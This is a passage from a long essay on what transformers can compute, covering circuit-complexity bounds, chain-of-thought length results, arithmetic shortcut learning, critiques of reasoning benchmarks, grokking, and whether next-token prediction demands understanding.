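
Computer scientists describe the power of such parallel methods with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates without loops, in which each gate turns some yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path through it, so depth measures how many steps have to happen one after another. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve under three conditions:

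- The gates are NOT, AND, OR and MAJORITY (which outputs yes if more than half of its inputs are yes), and a gate can take any number of inputs.
- The depth stays the same however long the input is.
- The number of gates grows no faster than some polynomial in the input length, such as n² or n³.

Parity is in TC0. If some of a MAJORITY gate's inputs are fixed in advance, the gate can test whether at least k of the remaining inputs are 1, for any chosen k. A parity circuit has one such gate for each k. The count is exactly k if "at least k" is true and "at least k + 1" is false, and a final OR gate checks whether this holds for some odd k. The circuit's depth doesn't depend on the number of bits. Adding and multiplying long numbers and finding the median of a list are also in TC0.

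### Why answering at once keeps a transformer inside TC0

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proven results on transformers and circuits. The basic proof converts a transformer into a circuit by building a small circuit for each operation in a layer and joining them. Attention averages information over many positions, and a constant-depth circuit needs MAJORITY gates to compute an average. Because the number of layers is constant, so is the depth of the whole circuit.

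What a transformer can compute depends on how precisely it stores its numbers. If the number of bits grows in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the input, a transformer that answers without intermediate tokens can solve only problems in TC0. That much precision is about enough to write down a position in the text, which takes 20 bits for a text of a million tokens. If the number of bits is fixed, the transformer can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class that lacks MAJORITY gates and does not contain parity. Unlimited precision would allow more, but no real machine has it.

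Kolaitis and Sengupta state these bounds for encoders, which have no mask. They note that encoders are strictly more powerful than decoders without chain of thought, so the limit also applies to those decoders. The limit is nearly exact, because a transformer whose vectors may grow polynomially with the input can solve every problem in TC0.

### Tracking five objects

Suppose five objects, A to E, stand in a row, and someone repeatedly swaps the objects in two places. The task is to work out the final arrangement.

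| Swap | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| places 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| places 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| places 2 and 3 | C E B D A |
| places 1 and 5 | A E B D C |
| places 4 and 5 | A E B C D |

Counting doesn't help here, because the order of the swaps matters. Doing the second swap first would give E B A D C after two steps instead of C B E D A.

Tracking objects through a sequence of swaps doesn't require one step per swap, because any two consecutive rearrangements combine into one. Combining neighbours in pairs, then pairs of pairs, reduces 1,024 swaps to one rearrangement in ten rounds. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of swaps, which puts the task in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with logarithmic depth. With four or fewer objects the task is also in TC0, but in the 1980s David Barrington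 proved that with five it is as hard as any problem in NC1. So if the constant-depth circuits of TC0 could track five objects through any number of swaps, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

Most complexity theorists think the classes differ. If they are right, no decoder with a fixed number of layers can do the task for inputs of every length without writing out intermediate steps before it answers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, draw the same conclusion about simulating finite automata in general. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states that reads one symbol at a time and changes state according to fixed rules. An automaton with 120 states, one for each arrangement of five objects, can do the swap task.

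Nobody has proved that TC0 and NC1 differ, and a proof does not seem close. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), no explicit problem is known that TC0 circuits of more than a small constant depth cannot solve. Kolaitis and Sengupta list it as an open question whether TC0 even differs from P, the much larger class of problems solvable in polynomial time. A paper that OpenAI published in November 2026 proved that circuits for checking whether all the items in a list are different must grow faster than linearly with the list's length, as Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reported. All earlier lower bounds of this kind were linear. The new bound doesn't separate TC0 from NC1, since TC0 circuits may grow as any polynomial. General agreement among theorists is also weaker evidence than it used to be,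 because many relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis until AI models refuted it in October 2026.

Even if the conjecture is true, it may matter little in practice, because it concerns inputs of every possible length. The pairing method suits a decoder because, in each block, attention can fetch the rearrangement stored a certain distance back, and the feed-forward layer can combine it with the one already there. For five objects, this takes at most 125 simple checks of the form "if the earlier rearrangement moves place i to place j, and the later one moves j to k, the combination moves i to k". The distance doubles with each block, so 20 blocks are enough for about a million swaps, and GPT-3 has 96 blocks. This does not show that training would find the method.

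### Writing the arrangement down

A model allowed to write intermediate tokens doesn't need the pairing method, because it can write out the table above one row at a time. To write the next row, it needs only the last row and the next swap. Attention can find both, and a few layers can apply the swap. Each row takes a fixed amount of work, and a thousand swaps take a thousand rows. The limit on sequential steps still applies to each token, but not to the whole answer.

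What a decoder can compute then depends on how many intermediate tokens it may write.

| Intermediate tokens, for an input of length n | What the decoder can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Any finite automaton, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
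| Unlimited | Anything that any computer can compute |

All five rows assume precision that grows with the logarithm of the total length, including intermediate tokens. The claims that a decoder *can* do something need more assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use an idealised attention in which each head splits its weight evenly among the positions it selects and gives the rest exactly zero. They also assume that a position can attend to earlier positions but not to itself, and that the network can normalise selected parts of a vector, whereas standard models normalise the whole vector. Their upper limits on what a decoder can compute hold with or without these changes.

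**Logarithmic chains.** Merrill and Sabharwal's own bound left open whether a logarithmic number of tokens might help a little. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a tighter result that keeps the decoder in TC0, and *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) gives a short proof of the same kind of limit. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the number of possible chains of c·log₂ n tokens is

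V^(c·log₂ n) = n^(c·log₂ V)

which is polynomial in n. A circuit can therefore include a separate part for every possible chain. Each part checks, for all the tokens at once, whether the model would have written that token after the ones before it, and whether the chain leads to "yes". One OR gate then combines the parts, so the depth barely increases.

The proof relies on the number of possible chains growing polynomially with input length, but that number can still be extremely large. With the gpt-oss vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and an input of 1,024 tokens, ten intermediate tokens allow about 10⁵³ different chains. So the theorem doesn't show that ten intermediate tokens are useless to a real model.

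A decoder that writes polynomially many tokens can solve only problems in P, because computing each token takes polynomial time. To show that it can solve every problem in P, Merrill and Sabharwal made a decoder simulate a Turing machine, which is an idealised computer with an endless tape, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. The decoder writes one token for each step of the machine, recording what the machine wrote and which way the head moved.

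The hard part of simulating a Turing machine with a decoder is working out which symbol is under the tape head, since the decoder has no tape. It has to work out the head's current position from all the past moves, find the last time the head was there, and read off the symbol that the machine wrote then. Attention computes averages rather than sums, so if the head is at cell 3, the decoder gets 3/10 after ten steps but 3/20 after twenty, and it has to treat both as the same cell.

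Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with a trick they call the layer-norm hash. The decoder also stores 1/10 or 1/20 and normalises the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) to length one, where x is the cell and i the number of steps. Dividing by the length cancels i, so both visits to cell 3 give the same vector. For cells q and k, the dot product of the normalised vectors is

(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1))

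which equals 1 only when q = k. For cells 3 and 4 it is 0.997. For cells 1,000 and 1,001 it falls short of 1 by about 5 × 10⁻¹³, and the 32-bit numbers that computers commonly use could not tell the difference. This is why the theorem lets precision grow with length. It also suggests that trained models don't work this way.

**Unlimited chains.** A system is Turing complete if it can imitate any Turing machine, however long the machine runs. Early proofs that transformers are Turing complete assumed unlimited precision or idealised attention. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof for ordinary softmax attention with logarithmic precision.

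### How long the chain has to be

A longer chain of thought takes more computation, so it matters whether a model could solve a problem with a much shorter chain than the obvious one. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that for several problems it could not, assuming each attention head puts all its weight on a single position. Computing parity, the middle digit of a product or the median requires a chain at least proportional to the length of the input. Deciding whether a path connects two points in a network requires a chain at least proportional to the number of links times the logarithm of the number of points.

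The argument shows that fixing a modest fraction of the input symbols can determine where the heads attend, so that each vector in the network depends on only a few of the remaining symbols. If the chain is short, fixing a few more symbols for each token in the chain determines the whole chain, and with it the answer, while other symbols are still free to vary. But flipping any single bit changes the parity of a string, so no short chain can compute parity.

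The result also applies to tracking the five objects. If every swap exchanges either places 1 and 2 or places 4 and 5, then A ends up in place 1 exactly when the number of swaps of the first kind is even. Tracking the objects therefore solves parity, and needs a chain whose length is at least proportional to the number of swaps. Amiri and colleagues assume a fixed number of layers, so the pairing method avoids this bound only if the number of layers grows with the input.

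Amiri and colleagues also trained small transformers on parity for strings of up to 500 bits, giving them only every k-th step of the obvious chain. The models succeeded when k was about 3 or less. Filler tokens, which give the model extra passes but record nothing, helped much less, and in theory solving parity with filler alone would take a chain longer than any polynomial in the string's length. For multiplying two N-digit numbers, however, Amiri and colleagues found a chain whose length is proportional to N log N, compared with N² for the method taught in school.

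These bounds are for the worst case and for hard attention. They leave open whether softmax attention allows shorter chains that a model could also learn. Softmax transformers can in principle compute parity without a chain, but in practice transformers consistently struggle to learn parity on long strings unless their training includes the intermediate steps.

### One model for every length

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, object that much of the earlier theory uses a different transformer for each maximum length, whereas people use one language model for inputs of every length. They prove that a single fixed-precision transformer cannot do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even with a chain of thought, partly because the numbers that encode positions eventually repeat. Fixed precision can also severely limit other designs.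 Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, show that a fixed-precision transformer with a separate encoder and decoder and no position information always ends up repeating itself if it never stops.

Qiao and colleagues also have a result for perfect precision. If two inputs of n tokens differ in one token before the last, the model's final scores differ by at most

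C · (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where L is the number of blocks and C is a constant for that model. This shrinks to zero as n grows, because softmax spreads its weight over more and more positions. One changed digit should change the answer to a sum, so a model that has to prefer its answer by some fixed margin must eventually fail.

With 96 blocks and C equal to 1, the bound doesn't fall below 1 until the input is about 10²⁶⁴ tokens long. So the theorem rules out Turing completeness in the strict sense, but it puts no useful limit on a model the size of GPT-3.

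*Ask, and It Shall Be Given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) constructs one finite decoder that can compute any computable function, on inputs of any length, if the prompt contains the right program. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and hard attention, which can put all its weight on the best match however long the text is. Under those assumptions, the dilution that Qiao and colleagues rely on doesn't happen, so both theorems can be true even though they seem to be opposites.

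No physical computer is strictly Turing complete either, because its memory is finite. People call laptops Turing complete because adding memory is enough to extend what they can do. Qiao and colleagues show that something similar is true of a language model inside an agent, a program that calls a fixed model repeatedly and keeps its working state in an external memory. On each turn, the model decides whether to stop and then carries out one small operation, while simple tools move text in and out of the memory. For any Turing machine, some agent of this kind reproduces it exactly, using transformers with fixed precision and a constant number of layers. The tools are the same for every Turing machine, so they can't contain the solution to a particular problem.

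They tested the idea on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. A single model could reason step by step but had to answer in one response. On each turn, the agent used the same model to choose the next operator and compute its result, which a tool then wrote back into the expression. With 30 operators, the agent was ahead by 23 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM-4.5-Air. On short expressions, it was sometimes no better or even worse, since a mistake on any turn makes the final answer wrong. All three models are far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the gap may be a different size for stronger models.

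This matters for the system reading, which is worth arguing about only if the model does the reasoning and the harness does not. In the experiment, the tools only kept track of the expression and never chose an operator or did any arithmetic, so the gain came from better bookkeeping.

### Repeating layers instead of writing tokens

A looped transformer gets more sequential steps by applying the same block many times before it outputs a token. With L loops, it is equivalent to an ordinary decoder L times as deep whose repeated blocks share parameters, so it still fits the same-architecture reading. Its depth can also change with the problem.

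*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) shows how a transformer can replace some of the tokens it writes with loops through its layers. The paper starts from an earlier construction in which a small transformer imitates a Turing machine by writing tokens. Running L loops per token divides both the number of tokens and the context window the model needs by L. With ten loops per token, a computation that took a million tokens and a window of 50,000 would take 100,000 tokens and a window of 5,000. The total work stays roughly the same, and L can't exceed a limit that depends on how much memory the computation uses.

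The construction assumes that the model starts with the right intermediate results stored for every loop. Zhou and Lu don't count the computation needed to produce these results or show that a model would produce them by reading a prompt in the normal way. They present their remarks about real models as conjectures, including that the length of a chain of thought may be a poor guide to how much sequential computation a model has done, and that the hidden steps may be hard to learn from text because next-token prediction gives no direct feedback on them.

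### Whether Turing completeness is too cheap to matter

Very simple machines are Turing complete. The one that Qiu and colleagues' decoder simulates has seven kinds of instruction: halt, move left, move right, write 0, write 1, jump if the cell contains 0, and jump if it contains 1. Nobody thinks this machine is intelligent. It does something clever only when given a clever program, and in their theorem that program is in the prompt. The agent theorem has the same weakness, since its transformers need only store the rule table of the Turing machine they simulate.

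I think this objection is right about what Turing completeness can't show.

Turing completeness is easy to achieve, which helps support the first premise, because that premise requires only the absence of a barrier. It is not evidence that a decoder is intelligent or that a larger one will be.

The premise also requires a feasible size and running time, and the theorems give little evidence of either. Suppose a program could reproduce human thinking by simulating a brain with 10¹⁴ connections. Some prompt would then make Qiu and colleagues' decoder run that program, but it would need at least one token for each step. At 1,000 tokens a second, updating every connection once would take about 3,000 years. Merrill and Sabharwal make a milder version of this point, noting that even a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably impractical. If decoders do reach general intelligence,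 they will use much more efficient procedures than the ones in these proofs.

The theorems also don't count against general intelligence in a decoder. The limits on fixed depth apply to models that must answer at once, and even the strict reading lets a base model write out its working if the prompt elicits it. The limits also concern inputs of unbounded length, while every test of human-level ability uses inputs of bounded length. A person couldn't track a thousand swaps at a glance either, and would work through them one by one, probably on paper. To rule out general intelligence, a theorem would have to show that no decoder of practical size, using a practical number of tokens, could do some task that people can do at lengths they can manage. None of these results comes close to showing that.

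Results on what a transformer can compute don't show that training will find the right parameters. For example, softmax transformers can express a solution to parity, but training on long strings consistently fails to find it.

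## Whether training finds general solutions

The second premise in the case for scaling, that training finds a general solution, can fail even on school arithmetic. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny transformer, with two layers of four attention heads each, on 80,800 multiplications of four-digit numbers. It got fewer than 1 percent of new problems right. They then trained an identical network on the same problems with the working written out as tokens, and removed a few more of those tokens on each pass through the data until only problems and answers remained. This network got 100 percent right without writing any working, so a network of this size can solve the problems, but ordinary training didn't find the solution. With ordinary training, a larger network with 12 layers of eight heads also stayed at about 1 percent.

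### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on some or all of the training examples without being the general rule. Multiplication allows many shortcuts. For example, the product of 8,331 and 5,015 is 41,779,965. Its last two digits depend only on the last two digits of each number, so 31 × 15 = 465 is enough to find the 65. A rough estimate, 83 × 50 = 4,150, gives the first two digits. The four middle digits are harder because they depend on many partial products and the carries between them.

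The network that failed in Bai and colleagues' experiment learned only the easy digits of the answer. It learned the last two and the first, then the third from the end, but never the middle four. It got about 81 percent of individual digits right but almost no whole answers. It was stuck at a local optimum, where small changes to the parameters no longer lower the loss. When Bai and colleagues added a second training signal that rewarded the network for tracking the running sum behind each digit, it reached 99 percent accuracy without writing out any working. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 40-digit numbers multiplied by a single digit, where transformers learned the digits from both ends regardless of the order they wrote them in.

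Other shortcuts work on every training example and fail only beyond them. If all the sums in the training data use three-digit numbers, the rule "add the third digits to get the last digit of the answer" is always right in training but fails on five-digit numbers. This rule and the general one have the same training loss, so the training data don't favour the general one. Researchers therefore often test for shortcuts by giving a model longer inputs than it trained on. Success on these is called length generalisation.

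### Faith and Fate

Among the experiments that critics of scaling cite most often, the first were in *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023). The paper used three tasks that require many dependent steps: long multiplication, logic grid puzzles, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking any two neighbours. GPT-4 got 59 percent of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right.

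To test whether GPT-3 only lacked practice at multiplication, "Faith and Fate" (Dziri et al., 2023) fine-tuned it on about 1.8 million problems, which covered most of the possible problems up to a certain size. The model was nearly perfect on unseen problems of those sizes but failed on larger ones. It failed in the same way when trained on the written steps as well as the answers. The paper also extended training to 420,000 steps, at a cost of $50,000, to see if the general rule would appear late, but it did not.

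Two further findings suggest that GPT-3 relied on shortcuts. It tended to get a problem right when the intermediate calculations had appeared often in its training data. It also correctly answered some four-digit by two-digit multiplication problems, a size it had not trained on, but 82.3 percent of those correct answers followed written working with at least one mistake, so the working can't have produced them.

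This is good evidence about what GPT-3 learned. Dziri and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if each step has a fixed chance of going wrong and mistakes rarely cancel out, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. The proof would apply equally to a person who never checked their work, but a model that notices and corrects its mistakes does not satisfy the proof's assumptions.

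### GSM-Symbolic

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple, tested whether models could solve school mathematics problems or had only become familiar with a popular set of them. The researchers turned 100 questions from the GSM8K benchmark into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They also made versions with extra conditions, and versions with a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question with such a remark, Oliver picks 44 kiwis, then 58, then twice the first number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

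| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results to suggest that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically. The evidence for this is uneven. The drop from changing only names and numbers is small for the best models, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that it is not statistically significant under the test Desi Ivanova and colleagues proposed in a reply. The irrelevant remarks lower scores much more, and a student who understood the kiwi problem would probably not subtract five. But with either the extra conditions or the irrelevant remarks,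 scores fall far less for the stronger models in the table. If the architecture or next-token prediction itself caused the weakness, it would be odd for it to shrink this quickly between models that share both.

### The Illusion of Thinking

Another Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), made the same kind of case against reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that can be made arbitrarily large, and checked every move with a simulator. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Another was River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may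 be near someone else's agent unless their own is there.

Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size, around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. The models also wrote shorter chains of thought once the puzzles became too hard. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help, even though the models then only had to follow it.

The most widely read rebuttal was Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, who credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen made three main points:

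- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so the Apple team had marked models wrong for failing to do the impossible.
- Models sometimes cut a long list of moves short on purpose. One wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".
- When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models did very well, though he ran only a few trials.

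Lawsen was right about River Crossing, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible cases but replied that their models had already failed at three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Lawsen's explanation for the Tower of Hanoi is less convincing. By his estimate of ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000 the models had. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255. The short program is also weak evidence of reasoning, because it is a standard textbook exercise that the models had probably encountered in training.

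An independent replication partly supported both sides. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, to rule out output length as the cause, and it still failed at around eight disks. On River Crossing, it solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. It also solved puzzles with a two-seat boat, which the models Apple tested had failed at three pairs. Its worst results were on four and five pairs with a three-seat boat, where few sequences of moves work.

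### Wrong rule or unreliable execution

A model that has learned the wrong rule and a model that follows the right rule unreliably both fail on long problems, and accuracy alone can't tell them apart. The shape of the decline can help. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that attention puts slightly wrong weights on the tokens in a text, that these small errors add up as the text gets longer, and that the model outputs a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which an error can push the output. When q is 2, it simplifies to

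accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r·c²))

where c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98 percent at length 50, 63 percent at 100, 22 percent at 200 and 6 percent at 400. Plotted on a graph, this looks like a sudden collapse of reasoning, although the model is doing the same thing at every length.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on about 200,000 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The eight tasks included the Tower of Hanoi, as well as multiplication and the list problem from *Faith and Fate*. For the Tower of Hanoi, they gave the models the algorithm and shuffled the disk labels so that a memorised solution would not work. The formula fitted almost every task. Raju and Netrapalli also reduced the errors without any training. When they told Flash to rewrite each number as a polynomial, which labels every digit with its place, it multiplied more accurately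 than the stronger Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition, where its accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro used different methods for different lengths, and its errors fitted the formula once the prompt required a single method. So the critics seem to be right that some models lack one consistent procedure even for addition, but much of the "collapse" on long puzzles looks like ordinary unreliability.

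Unreliability is also easier to fix. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, by having separate model calls vote on each move. The system's builders divided up the task, so the result is weak evidence about whether the model could have organised the work itself. The models of late 2026 provide better evidence. They have produced long proofs of new theorems that passed machine checking, and it is hard to see how a model could do so by matching stored solutions.

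### Generalising to longer inputs

Some small networks do extend a rule far beyond their training range. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) trained specialised models to add numbers of at most three digits and multiply numbers of at most five. Several of them could then add 5,000-digit numbers and multiply 1,000-digit ones, the largest sizes tested. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made up of nines takes about 50 million steps. The models learned from examples of an expert's individual steps, and success varied with the training schedule. The paper also constructs "spurious" controllers that reproduce the expert's steps on small problems, so the examples alone did not guarantee that a model would learn the right rule.

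Results for ordinary transformers depend a lot on how the training presents the task. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) raised accuracy on long division from 4 to 60 percent by breaking the method into single-digit steps and teaching them in order. The same networks could do the smaller multiplications inside a long multiplication but made mistakes when adding as many as nine results at once.

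A 2024 conjecture by Hattie Zhou and colleagues may explain part of this. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) summarises it as the claim that a transformer can generalise to longer inputs if the task has a sufficiently simple program in RASP, a programming language whose operations imitate those of a transformer. Some tasks have a simple program only if the model writes out the intermediate steps.

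In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) argue from work of this kind that standard training alone rarely teaches models to recombine familiar parts in new ways. They think this ability requires either data covering the relevant combinations or an architecture that matches the structure of the task, and they would rather build small specialist models from explicit rules and knowledge graphs. A defender of scaling can accept most of this diagnosis, because pretraining on trillions of tokens covers far more combinations than any of these experiments did. The remaining disagreement is over how many of the important combinations the data will cover, which can't be settled by laboratory experiments on arithmetic.

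### Grokking

The most direct evidence that gradient descent can replace memorised answers with a general method comes from networks that generalise long after they have fit their training data. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. In one run, the network got almost every training example right within 1,000 steps but took nearly a million steps to do as well on examples it had not seen. The researchers called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

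Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what one such network had learned. It was a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113, and they had trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network represented each number a as a point on a circle, given by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is a multiple of 2π/113. It then combined two numbers with the trigonometric identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

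and a matching one for the sine. It scored each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 only when c is correct. With a single value of w, the closest wrong answers score 0.998, which is almost a tie. The network used several values, and because each has different near misses, adding the scores makes the right answer stand out.

The model developed the circular method gradually, while its accuracy on unseen pairs was still poor. Training included weight decay, which constantly shrinks the parameters. Memorising thousands of separate answers takes larger parameters than the circular method does, so weight decay eventually removed the memorised answers. Accuracy on unseen pairs then rose quickly.

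Bai and colleagues found that a network they had successfully trained to multiply represented digits with sines and cosines. They cite one study that found large language models adding with trigonometry and another that found language models relying on a collection of heuristics for arithmetic. Both studies could be right, since a model may have a general method and still use shortcuts.

Grokking is limited evidence for scaling because the unseen pairs come from the same table as the training pairs. No number is larger than 112, so the network never has to handle a longer problem. Grokking also needs a very long training run on a small dataset. Dziri and colleagues' expensive attempt to induce it for multiplication failed. Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), speculates that training enormous networks on small, carefully filtered datasets at high learning rates would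 produce this kind of generalisation more widely, but he rates the idea "unlikely" to be correct.

### A proof that learning cannot work

None of this evidence would matter if learning human-like intelligence from data were computationally impossible. In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues published a proof that it is.

1. Human cognition produces suitable behaviours in response to situations. An engineer can draw as many examples of situations and behaviours as she likes, with no errors in them, and may use any learning method.
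2. The method has to output a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that picks suitable behaviours noticeably more often than chance. This is a very low bar.
3. The method has to be tractable, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the situations.
4. Consider a different problem. Given samples of labelled strings, decide whether some short program predicts every label or whether no short program does noticeably better than guessing. Shuichi Hirahara had shown in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, so a fast way to solve it would give a fast way to solve every problem in NP, a huge class that includes many scheduling and logic problems.
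5. Now give those strings and labels to the engineer's method as if they were situations and behaviours. If the program it returns beats guessing on fresh samples, a good short program exists. If not, none does.
6. The method would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly, with the help of some randomness. Nearly all computer scientists think this is impossible, so the method cannot exist.

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist, replied that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the distribution of situations and behaviours when it uses labelled strings to stand in for human behaviour. The proof requires a method that succeeds on any distribution, including those built to encode the hardest problems in NP. An engineer who wants to imitate people only needs a method that works on the distribution people produce, and that can be easy even when the general problem is intractable.

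The proof depends on this step, which fails because nothing in the proof relies on a fact about people. The same proof would work if "human behaviour" were replaced by "labelling photographs of animals", yet neural networks learn to label photographs without much trouble. Even GPT-2 predicted human writing far better than chance.

Guerzhoy names two obstacles to repairing the proof. It would need to define "human-like" precisely, so that it could use some property of human behaviour that makes it hard to learn. It would also have to account for the inductive biases of particular learning systems, meaning the kinds of solution they tend to find first. Van Rooij and colleagues could fairly answer that nobody has proved human behaviour easy to learn either. But that would leave the question open rather than establish the impossibility they claimed, and experiments on what trained networks learn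 are a better guide to the answer.

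## Whether predicting text well requires understanding

Gradient descent sometimes finds a general rule and sometimes stops at shortcuts, so a lot depends on what the training signal rewards. For a base model the signal is next-token prediction, and the third premise is that predicting text well enough demands general abilities. Sutskever made his case for it in March 2023, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that next-token prediction could match people but not surpass them. His answer amounts to an argument in five steps:

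1. People wrote the text, and they wrote it about a world.
2. The patterns in the text therefore come from what those people thought, felt and did, and from what the world is like.
3. Predicting the text well means modelling whatever caused the patterns.
4. A good enough predictor therefore understands people and the world they write about.
5. Such a predictor can also extrapolate. Ask what a person of great insight and ability would do, and it can work out an answer even if no such person has ever existed.

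Sutskever qualified the last step, saying it should work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". In the same interview, he said AGI would quite likely not take exactly the same form as the models of the time.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the central idea the "compression hypothesis". Its proponents expect a model with low loss on new text to have found a compact summary of the data, and they infer that the most compact summary must be something like a simulation of the world. Even if they are right that the model has found a compact summary, that inference needs its own support.

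### Loss, entropy and compression

Suppose p gives the true frequency of each possible next token in some context, and q gives the probabilities the model assigns. The expected loss splits exactly into two parts:

expected loss = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) = −the sum over tokens of p × log₂ p

D(p‖q) = the sum over tokens of p × log₂(p/q)

H(p) is the entropy, the unpredictability that remains in the text given the context, and no model can remove it. D(p‖q) is the divergence, the extra loss that comes from the model's probabilities being wrong. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. (Base 2 gives the loss in bits. Multiplying by 0.693 gives the natural-log figures that companies usually report.)

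As an example, imagine a diary in which each entry gives the air pressure, "low" or "high" equally often, and then the weather, "rain" or "dry". Rain follows low pressure nine times in ten, and dry weather follows high pressure nine times in ten. Here is how three models would do on the weather word:

| Model | Probability it gives the usual outcome | Entropy | Divergence | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
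| Ignores the pressure | 0.5 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 1.000 bits |
| Uses the pressure, but is overconfident | 0.99 | 0.469 | 0.208 | 0.677 bits |
| Matches the true frequencies | 0.9 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 bits |

A token's loss in bits is also its length under an ideal code, so the weather words of a thousand entries would take about 1,000 bits with the model that ignores the pressure, 677 with the overconfident one and 469 with the accurate one. Conversely, a compressor that encodes a text in ℓ bits in effect assigns it a probability of about 2^−ℓ, so better compression also means better prediction.

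The diary partly supports Sutskever. Using the pressure saves half a bit per entry because pressure and rain are connected. But the accurate model needs only the correlation. It would reach 0.469 bits whether it represented low pressure as causing rain, represented rain as causing low pressure, or didn't represent causation at all.

### The imitation ceiling

In the formula, the divergence reaches zero when the model reproduces the frequencies in the text, including the frequencies of the text's mistakes. This is the flaw in an argument some people used to make, that a perfect predictor would be superintelligent because it could predict anything, including the answers to unsolved questions.

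Nearly everyone who writes "5 + 4 =" goes on to write 9, so the loss rewards arithmetic. People who write "The solution to this unsolved problem is" are mostly cranks, jokers, or careful authors about to explain that nobody knows, so the loss rewards a good guess about which of them is writing. Before November 2026, a base model that could have proved the Riemann hypothesis would have raised its loss by putting a high probability on the proof, because no document in its training data continued that way. The best prediction changes once the proof has been published and copied around the web, even if the model's mathematical ability stays the same.

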